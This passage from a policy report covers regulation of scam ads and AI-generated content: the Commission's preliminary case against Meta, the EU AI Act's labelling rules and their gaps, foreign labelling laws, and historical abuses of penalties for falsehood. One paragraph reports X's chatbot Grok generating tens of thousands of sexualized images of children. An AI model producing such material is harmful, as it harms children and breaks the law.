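A newer case is closer to this report's question. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect people from scam advertisements, which had appeared billions of times in the EU (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Some used AI-generated imitations of public figures to promote fake investments, and automated fake accounts often posted them in bulk. The Commission suggests that Meta verify its advertisers and exchange warnings with banks. Like the measures against spam, these focus on who pays and who gets paid, so they don't depend on recognizing each new version of an advertisement.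 The finding is preliminary, and Meta can still contest it.

Critics doubt that the Commission enforces the Act firmly enough. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) points to at least 23,000 sexualized images of children that X's chatbot Grok generated in late 2025 and early 2026. She asks what people can expect when the harm is more open to dispute, if regulators can't act effectively against plainly illegal material.

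### Laws that require AI labels

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required disclosure of some AI-generated content. Companies that provide AI systems must add a machine-readable mark to the text, pictures, audio and video those systems generate. Organizations that use AI professionally must visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

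AI-generated text doesn't need a visible label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) says that a quick grammar check doesn't count as review, and that the responsible person or organization should publish its identity and contact details. A hospital that checks its AI-drafted announcements can therefore avoid a label that might make readers trust them less. Readers still know whom to blame for an error, much as they would have under the register of printers that Milton favoured.

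The AI Act's labelling rules have large gaps. They don't apply to people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Platforms that only carry other people's content have no duty to label it, though the guidelines encourage them to preserve the marks. Someone running an open model on their own computer can leave the marks out. An anonymous foreign propagandist may be legally required to label a fake, but is unlikely to do so or to pay a fine.

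It is too early to measure the effects. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), companies had until 2 December 2026 to add marks to the output of systems already on the market. They can use a voluntary code, which the European Commission announced in June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic has explained how it will mark text from its Claude models.

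Other governments have set different labelling rules. China has required both visible labels and hidden marks on AI content since September 2025, and its platforms must look for unlabelled content. South Korea's labelling duty began in January 2026, but the government promised at least a year without fines. California's legislature set August 2026 as the start date for a law that requires large AI companies to mark pictures, video and audio, but not text. All these laws apply to accurate and false content alike, so they help people judge where a message came from but not whether it is true.

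### Penalties used against true speech

Authorities have often used penalties for falsehood against people who were telling the truth. Until 1695, with some gaps, England required a licence to print. Afterwards the government prosecuted critics for seditious libel, and truth was no defence. The US Sedition Act of 1798 allowed truth as a defence and required proof of malicious intent, but the governing Federalists still used it mainly against opposition editors and politicians. Congressman Matthew Lyon spent four months in jail for criticizing President John Adams and won re-election while he was there.

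At least 78 countries passed laws against false or misleading information online between 2011 and 2022, according to the Center for International Media Assistance. The Committee to Protect Journalists found 34 journalists in prison on false-news charges in 2020. These figures don't show how many of the punished reports were accurate, but in some well-known cases authorities clearly punished accurate statements. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading false statements after he warned colleagues about a new illness resembling SARS. The illness was COVID-19. Li died of it in February, and the police withdrew the reprimand in March.

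Even a well-meaning court can silence honest speakers if it makes mistakes. Suppose a liar gains $1,000 from a false story and has a 10% chance of being caught, so only a fine above $10,000 deters the lie. A journalist gains $200 from a true story but has a 3% chance that a court will wrongly find it false. Any fine above about $6,700 makes the true story not worth publishing, so a fine large enough to deter the liar also deters the journalist. Requiring proof of intent protects the journalist, but the same requirement protected Banbar.

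The measures that worked on drug companies are particularly dangerous if governments apply them to speech. Requiring manufacturers to prove that a drug works before selling it has probably saved many lives, but a similar rule for newspapers would bring back press licensing, since they would have to prove a story to an official before printing it.

Cutting off payments carries the same risk. In December 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, which had begun publishing genuine American diplomatic cables. No court had ordered them to. WikiLeaks said the blockade cost it 95% of its income. The few companies able to cut off spammers could do the same to a publisher that embarrassed a government, and the publisher would have little chance to appeal.

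Identity rules don't require officials to decide what is true, but they can expose people who have good reasons to be anonymous. From 2007, South Korea required people to verify their identity before commenting on large websites. The share of comments that regulators considered malicious fell by only 0.9 percentage points in the first year. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users from a company that had collected them. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law the next year.
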